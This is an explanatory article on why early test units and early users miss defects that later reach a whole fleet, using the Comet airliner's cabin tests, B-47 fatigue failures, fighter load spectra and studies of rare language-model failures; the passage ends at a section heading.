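# Unrepresentative lead units: how early tests and early users miss defects that later reach the whole fleet

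## What lead units are, and when their record holds for the fleet

A lead unit is an early copy of a product whose record people use to judge later copies. Sometimes they use a test article instead, which is a unit the maker builds or sets aside for testing and never puts into service. The fleet is all the copies in service or, for an AI model, all use of the model. Makers of aircraft, engines, batteries and AI systems rely on lead units because a defect costs little to fix when it is in three copies, but may have hurt someone by the time it is in three thousand.

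NASA's Fleet Leader Program for the space shuttle took its name from this idea. *Space Shuttle Fleet Leader Program at WSTF* describes how engineers at White Sands, New Mexico, put test articles of the shuttle's small steering thrusters through simulated flights and maintenance periods, so that age-related failures would appear on the ground before they affected the shuttles. When NASA needed to know what would happen if a leaking thruster was fired in orbit, the engineers tested this on the ground with the test articles.

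Suppose a bakery chain wants forty electric vans. In March it buys one and assigns it to its most experienced driver. By September the van has run for 900 hours without trouble, and the chain orders the other thirty-nine. The March van is the lead unit, and the forty together are the fleet. A van that the maker runs day and night on rollers in a laboratory and then scraps is a test article. Exposure means the hours, cycles or conversations during which a defect could have shown itself, and it can be much less than total use. If the heater valve sticks only in frost, that defect had almost no exposure between March and September, although the van went out every day.

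The bakery has good grounds for its order only if the March van was representative, meaning it matched the fleet in every respect that affects whether a defect shows. An unrepresentative unit can have a clean record that is accurate but misleading. The Boeing 787's battery, for example, passed its tests and then failed in airline service in 2013.

### Four ways to differ

A lead unit can differ from the fleet in build, in use, in environment and in scale.

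Over the summer the van maker may change its battery supplier, or pass the work from the engineers who assembled the first vans to a production line. The September vans then differ in build from the first ones and contain parts that nobody has driven. Software testers face the same problem. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) examines how many clean tests it takes to support a numerical claim about a program. It identifies two assumptions behind any such claim, that the test hardware replicates the hardware in service and that the mix of test cases matches the mix of inputs the program will receive in service.

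That mix of inputs falls under use. The experienced driver brakes early and takes kerbs slowly, and the chain gave him the suburban round. The fleet will include drivers in their first week, carrying too much bread on Christmas Eve. Environment is whatever surrounds the copy, whoever operates it, such as cold, road salt, or a damp yard instead of a heated garage.

Scale covers effects that appear only when many copies run at once. For example, a bakery's forty vans return to the depot at six in the evening and all plug in, which blows the depot's main fuse. One van could charge there for ten years without blowing it. No trial with one van is representative for this kind of defect, however carefully the bakery chooses the driver and the season.

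Most differences between a lead unit and the rest of the fleet do not matter; the March van may be white and the others blue, for example. Whether a difference matters depends on the defect, so the same lead unit can be representative for one defect and useless for another. The March van is a fair guide to how fast the seat fabric wears but a poor guide to heater defects.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that hours of operation fall into several conditions, such as frost and no frost. Call w the share of the fleet's hours in each condition, and p the failure rate there. The fleet's overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

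fleet rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The lead units fail by the same rule, with their own shares v in place of the fleet's:

lead rate = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + …

These sums can account for all four kinds of difference if we define the conditions broadly enough. For example, "has the new supplier's battery" is a condition, and the March van's share of it is zero. "Forty vans charging together" is also a condition.

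Software engineers call the set of shares w an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and proposed that developers divide their effort, including testing, according to it. In software, the p of a single input is often one or zero, because the input either triggers the fault or does not, so the only uncertainty is which inputs will arrive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure as this kind of sum over all the demands that users make, and concludes that two people running the same program can have different failure rates if one more often asks for something that triggers the fault.

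He gives an example with real scores. In an earlier evaluation GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions are nine-tenths of the easier kind would see about 87% correct answers. Reverse the mix and the figure drops to about 59%, with no change to the model. (The mixes are made up for the illustration; nobody measured them.)

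Suppose the heater valve sticks at a rate of once per 10,000 hours below freezing and never sticks otherwise. The fleet spends 30% of its hours below freezing. The bakery runs several lead vans this time, but they spend only 2% of their hours below freezing. The fleet's failure rate is 0.3 × 1/10,000, or 30 per million hours, and the lead vans' rate is 0.02 × 1/10,000, or 2 per million hours. If failures arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in a trial is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of failures. The table compares the lead vans with a representative trial of the same size.

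| Hours in the trial | Lead vans (2% below freezing): expected failures | Lead vans: chance of a miss | Representative trial (30%): expected failures | Representative trial: chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 14% | 30 | practically nil |

In 10,000 hours, both trials would probably miss the valve defect. The lead vans' easy conditions can't be blamed for this, because even a perfectly representative trial of the same size misses the defect about three times in four. At 100,000 hours, the representative trial finds it nineteen times in twenty, but the lead vans find it only one time in five. By the time the fleet has run for a million hours, it has had about 30 stuck valves.

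### Too small, or unrepresentative

Being too small and being unrepresentative are therefore different faults in a trial, even though both end in a clean record followed by unexpected failures in the fleet. More hours fix a trial that is too small, but they fix an unrepresentative one slowly or not at all. If v is 2%, the lead vans need 1.5 million hours to reach the odds that a representative trial reaches in 100,000, because the fleet's share of freezing hours is fifteen times theirs. If v is zero, the expected number of failures stays at zero however long the trial runs, and the chance of a miss stays at 100%.

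Very rare faults are the clearest examples of defects that a trial misses only because it is too small. Edward Adams of IBM studied nine of the company's large software products and, in Zhao's account, found that about a third of the observed faults each appeared about once in 5,000 years of running. Ten copies on trial for a year would have a 99.8% chance of missing any one of these faults, even if their users perfectly represented all users. Five thousand copies in constant use would encounter it about once a year.

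Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, separated the two faults in more general terms. In their account, a forecast of a new copy's dependability based on experience with earlier copies can be wrong for two reasons. The earlier copies are only a sample, and samples vary by chance. The new copy may also not belong to the population the sample came from, because some important aspect of it is new. Statistics can measure the first risk well. Assessing the second would require a measure of how similar two products or two settings are, and they wrote that no such measure exists for software.

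*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives a formula that shows how much an untested group of inputs can raise a program's estimated probability of failure. The paper divides the inputs into groups and estimates the probability of failure within each as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of clean tests in that group. The overall estimate is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by the group's share of real use. Suppose one group makes up 70% of use and another 30%. If a tester runs 7,000 clean tests in the larger group and 3,000 in the smaller, the estimate is about 0.0002. If all 10,000 are in the larger group, the estimate is 0.15, nearly all of it from the untested group, where the estimated probability of failure is 1/(2 + 0), or one half. Running ten times as many tests in the larger group would still leave the overall estimate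 at about 0.15.

The figure of one half assumes total ignorance, but an engineer may know the valve and its metal, and have good reason to think frost harmless to it. Most products reach the market on this kind of reasoning. Her confidence then rests on what she knows about valves, and the lead vans' record adds nothing to it.

In AI the same line runs through work on rare failures of language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the gap between test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models that process billions of queries a day. A small beta test, in which a limited group uses the model before release, can miss a failure because the queries after release are of a different kind, or just because there are so many more of them. (They call the second reason "scale". It means more exposure, with no suggestion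 that copies act on one another as the charging vans do.)

Their method compensates for having too few test queries. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model would produce the bad behaviour on any one attempt. A query that the model refused in testing might still draw dangerous instructions once in several hundred attempts. Estimating that chance is like measuring the wear on a valve before it sticks. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they can be extrapolated. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

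The extrapolation relies on the stated assumption that test and later queries come from the same distribution, so it can make a small trial more informative but cannot correct an unrepresentative one. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can partly reduce a difference in kind between the two sets of queries, but not when use changes over time.

### What a record without failures allows

A record with no failures still puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true rate is p per hour, the chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−pT). Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3.0/T. Any higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure, so engineers say they are 95% confident that the rate is no higher. At 60% confidence the limit is 0.92/T. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the American standards institute's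 statistics handbook, gives the same rule in terms of the mean time between failures. In its example, a system that runs for 800 hours without failing has, at 95% confidence, a mean time between failures of at least 267 hours, a third of the time it has run.

The choice of confidence level greatly changes how reliable a product sounds. Quanterion's *Better Reliability Predictions Using Experience Data*, a consultancy's guide, describes the 60% level as common practice when no failures have occurred. Its example is two notebook computers that each ran for a year without failing, a total of 17,520 hours. That record supports a mean time between failures of about 19,100 hours at 60% confidence, but only about 5,800 hours at 95%. The 60% figure is close to the result of pretending that one failure had occurred.

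After ten thousand clean hours, the bound lets the bakery say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 hours. This is true of the fleet, whose actual rate is 3 in 100,000. If the lead vans instead never meet frost and run for a million clean hours, the bound falls to 3 per million hours, but the fleet's actual rate is ten times that. The bound is still correct for the lead vans, and the error comes from applying it to the fleet.

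That reading assumes that future use will resemble past use. Littlewood and Strigini make this assumption explicit, calling reliability predictions "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation". The predictions succeed only if the failures engineers observe arise in much the same way as the failures they want to predict. When the data come from testing, the test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation. Littlewood and Strigini add that a product's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

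The bound also assumes that the failure rate stays constant over time. NIST defends this assumption by arguing that most systems spend most of their working lives in a period when the rate is roughly flat. Where it holds, testing a hundred vans for a hundred hours each provides as much evidence as testing one van for ten thousand hours. This matters a good deal for anything made of metal, because the assumption fails for parts that crack or wear out, and testing a hundred young vans then doesn't show what will happen to an old one.

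Even when both assumptions hold, a clean record justifies only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of lasting as long again is one half. If the bakery's lead vans run for 10,000 hours without failure, such an observer would give the fleet about a 1% chance of completing its first million hours without one. The most critical systems on airliners are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a thousand aircraft that met this requirement exactly would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, which implies a fleet exposure of about 100 million hours. No maker can run a trial that long, so the rest of the confidence has to come from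 knowledge of the design and from safety margins.

### Why lead units get gentle treatment

Lead units could fail either more or less than the rest of the fleet. Prototypes are often rougher than production copies and break more. But lead units also tend to get gentler use and an easier environment. A maker has few early copies, each is expensive, and a wreck can end the programme or frighten off buyers, so engineers keep the units indoors, inspect them after every outing and replace parts that start to look worn. Such a repair may never be recorded as a failure. The operators are test pilots, company staff or customers who volunteered, and they know they are handling an early copy. The first place of operation is usually close to the factory, with good roads or good weather and a specialist a short drive away.

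Most of these precautions are sensible, because if a new machine is going to fail, it should fail with a skilled operator in a quiet place. But the precautions that limit the harm from a failure also make the failure less likely during the trial. In the weighted sum, they push v towards zero in the conditions where p is high.

Makers can sometimes find defects better by deliberately making the trial harsher than the fleet's normal use. If the lead vans spend 90% of their 10,000 hours below freezing, the expected number of stuck valves is 0.9 and the chance of a miss is 41%, compared with 74% for a representative trial. Zhao compares a harsh trial to a driving lesson, where the instructor makes the learner repeat the hard manoeuvres, and a representative trial to a driving test, where the examiner wants to see something like normal driving. A harsh trial by itself overstates the fleet's failure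 rate, but the tester can correct for that by working out the rate in each condition and weighting it by the share of time the fleet spends in that condition. The correction is impossible for a condition in which the lead units spent no time, because there is no rate to weight.

A severe test of a mechanical product can also cover a range of milder conditions. A beam that carries twice its working load, for example, will normally carry its working load too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this does not work for software, because its failures come from particular and non-obvious combinations of events. There is usually no single quantity like load that a tester could increase.

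Both the representative trial and the corrected harsh one require the maker to know w, but before release the maker has only an estimate. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing for Maximizing Delivered Reliability* (2013) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact operational profile until the software is on the market. It shows with a numerical example that a test plan based on a wrong guess can deliver noticeably lower reliability than one that allows for the uncertainty. Similar products and market research can give a rough idea of the shares, but they help less with identifying the conditions, since a bakery that has never thought about frost, for example, will not have asked its drivers to record the temperature.

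## 1949 to 1958: the Comet's test cabin and the B-47's service loads

De Havilland, the British maker of the Comet, tested the airliner's pressure cabin harder than any country's rules required. The Comet first flew in July 1949, and in May 1952 it became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, so the pressure inside the cabin was about 8¼ pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside. Engineers called this difference P, and every flight loaded the cabin to P once and then released it.

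Two Comets crashed in the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. Lord Cohen, a senior judge, led the public inquiry with three technical assessors. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives their findings and a history of de Havilland's test articles.

### The front section's 18,000 loads

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and not to break below 2P. De Havilland chose a higher design figure and tested to 2P. It built two cabin sections for testing. The front one, 26 feet long, ran from the nose almost to the wing and had typical windows, hatches and a door.

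The engineers went as high as 2P because they wanted a wide margin against a window or door blowing out, and because they believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P. Fatigue is cracking caused by many thousands of repetitions of a load that the structure could easily carry once. The Air Registration Board, which drew up the British airworthiness requirements, shared the engineers' belief.

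De Havilland loaded the front section about 30 times to between P and 2P, and about 2,000 times to slightly more than P. A later passage of the inquiry report has a lower count of the early overloads, with two at 2P and nearly twenty between P and 2P. The company did not intend these loadings as a fatigue test.

Early failures in the wings of other transport aircraft had already persuaded engineers to test wings under repeated loads, and in the middle of 1952 they began to worry about cabins too. In June 1953 the Board proposed that makers load a cabin 15,000 times to somewhat more than P. The extra pressure allowed for scatter, the variation in fatigue life between structures built to the same drawings. The next month de Havilland went back to its front section and started a series of about 16,000 loads at P itself. The skin failed at a window corner in September, after the section had taken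 about 18,000 loads in all. The engineers were aiming for a life of 10,000 flights, and in July the most heavily used Comet had made only about 800.

This result misled the people who investigated the first crash. On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and all 35 people on board died. BOAC, the airline, stopped its Comet services while a committee of engineers looked for causes. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They also considered fatigue, mainly in the wing, but de Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 loads had removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March with modifications to the engines and other parts. Sixteen days later G-ALYY, known as Yoke Yoke, crashed near Naples after 900 pressurised flights.

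### The tank at Farnborough

Engineers at the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then carried out a full-scale fatigue test. Such a test loads a whole airframe, or a large part of one, repeatedly to find where and when it cracks. They took a Comet that had been in airline service, G-ALYU or Yoke Uncle, enclosed its cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. If they had used air, a bursting cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. In each cycle they applied the pressure P once and bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every thousand cycles they added a proof load, a single higher load to check strength, of 11 pounds per square inch, or 1⅓P.

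Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights for the airline. After another 1,830 pressure cycles in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin burst from a crack at the corner of an escape hatch window. It failed during a proof load, but the court thought that a few more ordinary cycles would have burst it anyway.

Even this test was gentler than airline service, because it did not reproduce engine vibration, air buffeting, or the loads of take-off and landing. P. B. Walker, who headed Farnborough's structures department, suggested that a life of 3,060 flights in the tank might mean about 2,500 in practice.

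A later experiment gives some idea of how much such omissions matter. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962), Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris describe loading another Comet cabin, G-ALYR, by pressure alone, without bending the wings. It lasted about twice as long as Yoke Uncle's, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that the simplifications that make a full-scale test practical are likely to make the aircraft last longer in the test than it would in service. They called the data meagre because they were comparing only two cabins.

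| Cabin | Loads | Cycles or flights at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Some 20 to 30 overloads of up to 2P, then P or slightly more | About 18,000 |
| G-ALYR | 747 flights, then pressure alone | 6,042 (failure imminent, so the engineers repaired it) |
| Yoke Uncle | 1,230 flights, then pressure and gust loads | 3,060 |
| Yoke Peter | Airline service | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke | Airline service | 900 |

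Scatter, the variation in life among nominally identical structures, explains part of this spread. In the Farnborough engineers' experience, lives under high stress vary by at least nine to one. The last three cabins in the table differ by little more than three to one, well within that range, but the front section lasted twenty times as long as Yoke Yoke. Engineers usually allow for scatter by dividing a tested life by a scatter factor. Even a factor of nine would have given a safe life of 2,000 flights from de Havilland's 18,000 cycles, but Yoke Peter failed at 1,290.

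### How an overload lengthens fatigue life

Arnold Hall, Farnborough's director, offered the court the explanation that the early overloads had strengthened the front section against fatigue. De Havilland had relied on a severe test to cover milder conditions, but the overloads had changed the metal in the test section.

The stress in a cabin's skin is highest near openings. The Farnborough engineers estimated from strain measurements on Yoke Uncle that at P the stress at the edge of the skin, near a window corner, was 43,000 pounds per square inch, against a breaking strength of about 65,000. De Havilland objected that, by this estimate, the stress in its own section at 2P would have been 86,000 and the section should have broken. The assessors answered that this calculation ignored the metal's ability to stretch.

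As a simplified example, suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently, or yields, at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and its stress rises no further after that.

1. As the pressure rises towards 2P, the stress at the corner reaches 55,000 and stays there while the metal stretches. The skin around it is under much less stress and stretches only elastically, like a spring.
2. When the pressure is released, the surrounding skin returns to its original size. The corner is now slightly too large for its place, so the skin around it squeezes it. The stress there falls by the full 86,000, from 55,000 of tension to 31,000 of compression. Engineers call this residual compression, because it remains when there is no load on the cabin.
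3. The next flight to P adds 43,000. Most of that goes into cancelling the compression, and the corner reaches only 12,000 of tension.

The stress still changes by 43,000 on every flight, but the overload shifts its mean from 21,500 of tension to 9,500 of compression. Tension at the corner therefore peaks at 12,000 on each flight instead of 43,000. Fatigue cracks grow when tension pulls their faces apart, so with the lower peak they start later and grow more slowly.

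Real metal gains some strength as it stretches, and the yield figure in the example is an assumption, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect. The court was also cautious about the size of the effect. It found that direct proof was impossible, but had no doubt that the overloads explained at least part of the difference between the front section and Yoke Uncle. Engineers already knew that people had sometimes overloaded structures on purpose to make them resist fatigue.

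Accounts of the Comet disagree about whether the airliners' own cabins also had a proof load, and how high it was. The inquiry report records one for Yoke Peter in November 1953, when engineers raised its cabin pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, or 1⅓P, after a repair to the passenger door. The highest pressure in Yoke Uncle's cabin, including during the proof loads in the tank, was also 1⅓P. These two records don't establish that every new cabin had a proof load, but both pressures were well below the 2P applied to the front section.

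In the simplified example, a proof load of 1⅓P would bring the stress at the corner to about 57,000, barely past the yield point, and leave almost no compression. If the metal yielded at 45,000, roughly the minimum that Atkinson and colleagues give for the skin alloy, the same load would leave about 12,000 of compression, compared with 41,000 after 2P.

Yoke Peter's proof load also gave no warning, and the aircraft broke up 474 flying hours later. Inspection would have been unreliable too, because Atkinson and colleagues found that a crack a quarter of an inch long, about the smallest they usually saw, appeared when roughly 90% of the cabin's life had gone. They had removed the paint from the window corners they examined, and doubted that an airline's inspectors would have found cracks so early.

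### Would a representative cabin have revealed the defect?

The front section differed from a real cabin in more than the overloads. De Havilland had closed the section's open end with a stiff bulkhead. The windows that mattered were close to this bulkhead, where the stresses might have been appreciably different, and the section had fewer windows than a complete cabin. The assessors could not tell whether the bulkhead made the structure stronger or weaker. Nobody can therefore say exactly how much of the extra life came from the overloads, the bulkhead, the missing flight loads or luck.

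A representative trial of the same size would still very probably have found the weakness. It would have put one complete cabin, never loaded above the proof load, through 18,000 cycles of pressure and gusts. Both complete cabins that engineers tested under repeated loads developed dangerous cracks before 10,000 cycles, the life de Havilland wanted. De Havilland applied its last 16,000 cycles in about two months. At that pace, a cabin like Yoke Uncle's would have burst within weeks, before either airliner was lost.

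One such test would not have given de Havilland a reliable safe life. Dividing Yoke Uncle's 3,060 cycles by a scatter factor of three gives 1,020 flights, and Yoke Yoke was lost after 900. But a window corner bursting at 3,060 cycles would have given the company good reason to measure the stress there and strengthen the skin.

### What the court said about blame

The court found that the Elba accident was not due to anyone's negligence. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. It did not try to calculate the peak at the edge, because it thought tests more trustworthy than calculation. Lord Cohen accepted that this was good engineering practice at the time, and that the company could not be blamed for relying on a static test. In such a test, engineers apply a large load without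 repeating it thousands of times.

The 1953 test is harder to excuse. R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court that he had known an earlier overload might lengthen a specimen's life. He had judged that the test so far exceeded the fleet's flying that any such increase could not matter yet. Lord Cohen thought this reasonable given what engineers then knew. Harper's margin was large, since 18,000 cycles is more than twenty times the 800 flights the leading Comet had made. But his argument held only if the overloads had little effect, and he had no measurement of that effect. The court recommended research on the subject, partly to stop the effect from making future design tests unreliable.

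The court advised that testing the redesigned Comet would probably require two complete cabins, one for static loads and one for repeated loads. Separate cabins keep the overloads of the static test away from the cabin used to measure fatigue life. The court based this advice on the knowledge of 1955 and left the conditions for certifying the new aircraft to the Air Registration Board. It also recommended much wider use of strain gauges, so that engineers would know the stress at the window corners instead of inferring it from the cabin's survival.

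### The B-47 enters service without a fatigue test

The American B-47 bomber had a different problem. Its makers had tested its strength, but nobody had established how long it would last under the loads its crews imposed on it. The B-47 was the most numerous bomber in Strategic Air Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for nuclear bombing. Three companies had built 2,041 of them by early 1957.

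According to Negaard (1980), in *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program*, the Air Force accepted the B-47's design on the basis of a static test in 1950 and a limited survey of the loads on a B-47 in flight from 1952 to 1954. The static test proved that the airframe could carry at least 150% of its design limit load, the largest load that the designers expected in service. More static tests could not have shown whether the airframe would withstand smaller loads repeated thousands of times, because static tests do not include repeated loading. The Air Force did not specify how many hours the aircraft should last, although it planned to keep the B-47 until 1965.

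The aircraft also became heavier and more powerful after the first prototype flew in 1947. That prototype weighed 125,000 pounds and had six engines of 4,000 pounds' thrust each. The later B-47E weighed up to 206,700 pounds and had engines of 6,000 pounds' thrust each, and crews sometimes used rockets to shorten the take-off run. Some of the extra weight was structural strengthening, but much of it was fuel and equipment.

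Boeing had designed the B-47 to bomb from high altitude, and crews mostly flew it that way for about ten years. In the second half of 1957, Strategic Air Command began flying it extensively at low level, where the air is more turbulent. Crews practised a violent manoeuvre for releasing nuclear weapons near the ground, and another that involved approaching low and climbing sharply before bombing. They also refuelled in the air more often, which required manoeuvring to stay in position behind the tanker. Repeated practice landings added further loads.

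Air Force engineers knew that these changes would shorten the aircraft's life, but had too little data to say whether the danger would begin at 500 hours or at 2,000. Negaard writes that the expense of measuring the loads was hard to justify as long as the bomber carried out its missions satisfactorily.

### Five losses in five weeks

| Date in 1958 | Place | Airframe hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
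| 13 March | Near Homestead, Florida | 2,077 | The centre section of the wing failed three minutes after take-off |
| 13 March | Tulsa, Oklahoma | 2,418 | The lower skin of the left wing failed and the wing broke off |
| 21 March | Near Avon Park, Florida | 1,129 | The aircraft broke up after a pull-up that exceeded its limits |
| 10 April | Near Langford, New York | 1,265 | The fuselage failed just before a refuelling rendezvous |
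| 15 April | MacDill base, Florida | 1,419 | The aircraft took off into a storm and broke up |

Negaard attributes the loss of 21 March to the pilot and the other four to fatigue. The evidence for fatigue is weaker in the last of those four, because investigators believed the pilot had met gusts of 80 to 100 miles per hour. Negaard does not separate the effect of low-level flying from those of extra weight, refuelling and landings. Low-level missions had become common only months before the losses, so damage from earlier years probably also contributed.

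The Air Force could not ground the fleet because national defence depended on it. In April it banned low-level flying except for take-off and landing, and limited speed, weight and manoeuvres. Mechanics then inspected and reinforced the aircraft in Project Milk Bottle, named after the shape of a 25-pound steel pin that they fitted where the wing joined the body. The project cost $62 million and modified 1,622 aircraft.

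### Three airframes tested in parallel

The engineers still didn't know how long the repaired bombers would last. They decided to fatigue-test three B-47s at the same time: one at Boeing in Wichita, one at Douglas in Tulsa, and one at the Langley laboratory of NACA, NASA's predecessor. For this they needed a load spectrum, a description of how often a structure meets loads of each size over a given period of use. They built it from Strategic Air Command's mission profiles, assuming a take-off weight of 170,000 pounds and flights of just over six hours. They knew there were gaps in the data and started programmes to fill them while the tests were running.

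The tests began in the summer of 1958 and within about a month had exposed a weakness that the crashes had not. On 8 August both upper longerons, the long beams that stiffen the fuselage, failed on Boeing's test article after 3,442 hours of real and simulated flying combined. The Douglas test article cracked in the same place on 13 September, at 3,022 hours. Boeing had fitted another fuselage, and that one cracked there on 16 September, at 2,156 hours. The same day, inspectors found longeron cracks in a B-47 in service that had flown 2,900 hours.

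Four cracks appeared between 2,156 and 3,442 hours, one of them on an aircraft in normal use, which suggests that the load spectrum was fairly representative for this part of the structure. Boeing designed a reinforcement, and the new longerons withstood more than 5,000 simulated hours on Boeing's own test article.

The wings lasted longer, since all three test articles had the Milk Bottle reinforcement or received it soon after testing began. NACA stopped after cracks appeared in the reinforcing plates at 5,468 and 5,818 hours. Boeing stopped at 6,922 hours, partly because its engineers had patched the wing so heavily that it no longer resembled a B-47's. The Douglas article reached about 10,000 hours before a lower wing panel failed in February 1959, less than four inches from where NACA's wing at Langley had failed. It would have failed earlier if Douglas had not repeatedly drilled holes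 at the ends of cracks to stop them growing. In June 1958 the Air Force had set a goal of 10,000 hours for all its bombers. By November it was confident of 3,000 hours for the repaired fleet and hoped for 5,000.

A fatigue test of one airframe before the B-47 entered service would probably have found some of these weak points, because the 1958 tests found them quickly even with imperfect load data. It would have been less useful for predicting when those points would fail. Engineers in 1950 would have chosen loads for a lighter aircraft flying at high altitude, so the test would probably have overestimated the life of the bombers flying in 1958.

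### A duty to measure real use

On 29 April 1958 General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, asked what the B-47 failures implied for other aircraft. Negaard quotes him as wanting to "learn what we bought in terms of service life". General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, informally approved a wider programme in June, and on 19 November he ordered every part of the Air Force to support it. The programme became the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, which was meant to control fatigue in the existing fleet, predict how long aircraft would last, and develop design and test methods that would prevent similar failures.

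The technical plan of June 1958 made fatigue tests a standard requirement for makers before the Air Force would trust a design. Engineers had previously used these tests mainly after an aircraft developed a structural problem. The plan called for measurements in flight first, so that the test loads would resemble operational use. It also required the Air Force to keep recording loads after the aircraft entered service and to use them to estimate its remaining life.

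In May 1958 the Air Force's supply command offered $150,000 for recording instruments on only six B-47s and six B-52s. The programme later made wider use of recorders that logged speed, altitude and the forces from manoeuvres and gusts. In 1969 an Air Force regulation made the whole programme compulsory for new aircraft, and a 1972 military standard added a requirement to track every operational aircraft throughout its life.

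The tracking was necessary because a sound fatigue test can become unrepresentative when an aircraft's mission changes. In a test programme that began in 1956, the wing of the F-104 fighter showed a life of about 9,000 hours under loads based on flying only as an interceptor. Negaard writes that this figure proved extremely optimistic when the Air Force later gave the aircraft other missions.

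## 1960s to 2000s: military aircraft flown harder than their fatigue tests

Several later aircraft had the same problem as the F-104. Engineers had to choose the loads for a fatigue test before any squadron had flown the aircraft, so they estimated how crews would fly it. The crews then flew it differently. In the best documented cases, the Air Force later measured the real loads and tested again, so the two tests' results can be compared.

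### From flight records to a test sequence

For a fighter, a load spectrum is mostly a count of manoeuvres. Engineers describe each manoeuvre by its load factor, the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, which is 1 in level flight and 6 in a 6 g turn. An accelerometer records the load factor, and engineers count how often it passes each level in 1,000 hours. They call these counts exceedances. A hypothetical fighter might have 10,000 exceedances of 3 g, 1,500 of 5 g and 100 of 7 g. Plotted against load factor, exceedances form a curve that falls steeply towards the high loads.

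The load factor does not by itself give the stress in the metal. Burd (2022), in *Fatigue Loads and Spectra Development*, describes the steps in between:

1. Engineers divide each typical mission into segments, such as take-off, climb, cruise and descent, with a weight, speed and altitude for each.
2. For each segment they calculate the loads on the wing, fuselage and tail in steady flight, and how much each extra g adds.
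3. They convert these loads into stresses at particular places, such as a row of bolt holes.
4. They combine the stresses with the exceedance counts and add events that happen once or a few times per flight, such as touchdown.

For a full-scale test, engineers then arrange the loads to resemble a series of flights, and machines apply them to the airframe in that order. This method was new in the 1960s and 1970s. Older machines could only repeat a load of one size, as the Dutch fatigue researcher Schijve explains in *Fatigue Life Prediction for Aircraft Structures and Materials* (1973), a set of lectures from AGARD, NATO's aerospace research body. Computer-controlled hydraulic equipment removed that restriction, but engineers still leave out many small loads to save time. *Spectrum Editing for a Full-Scale Fatigue Test of a Fighter Aircraft Wing* (2005) describes a sequence for the F/A-18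 that still contained nearly 135,000 different load conditions after engineers had aggressively cut it.

### Miner's rule and usage severity

Engineers need a way to add up the damage from loads of different sizes. The usual one is Miner's rule, which Palmgren used in 1924 and Miner published in 1945. If a part would break after N repetitions of some load, the rule assumes that each repetition uses up 1/N of the part's life. For a mixture of loads, with n repetitions of each, the damage is

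D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

and the part should break when D reaches 1.

We can treat the imaginary fighter's manoeuvres as load peaks of 4, 6 and 8 g. If we assume that a joint in its wing would survive 10,000 loads at 8 g and that damage rises as the fourth power of the load, halving the load allows sixteen times as many repetitions.

| Peak | Loads per 1,000 hours | Loads to failure | Life used per 1,000 hours |
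|---|---|---|---|
| 4 g | 8,500 | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| 6 g | 1,400 | 31,600 | 4.4% |
| 8 g | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

The total damage is 10.7% per 1,000 hours, so the joint should last about 9,300 hours. The moderate manoeuvres cause most of the damage because there are so many of them.

Usage severity is the damage per hour in actual use divided by the damage per hour in the test. If every load in service is 20% above the test spectrum, each term in the sum grows by a factor of 1.2⁴, so the usage severity is 2.07. The joint's life falls from 9,300 hours to about 4,500.

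A fatigue test often lasts two design lifetimes, which is 16,000 hours for a fighter designed to fly 8,000. At a usage severity of 2.07, that test represents only about 7,700 hours in the fleet, less than one design lifetime. With a scatter factor of two, it supports about 3,900 hours.

The fourth power is an assumption, and the right exponent depends on the material and the shape of the part. An exponent of three would give a severity of 1.73 in this example, and five would give 2.49. With any of these exponents, a small error in load causes a much larger error in estimated fatigue damage. At the fourth power, making every manoeuvre 19% harder does as much damage as flying twice as many of them.

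### Why the order of the loads matters

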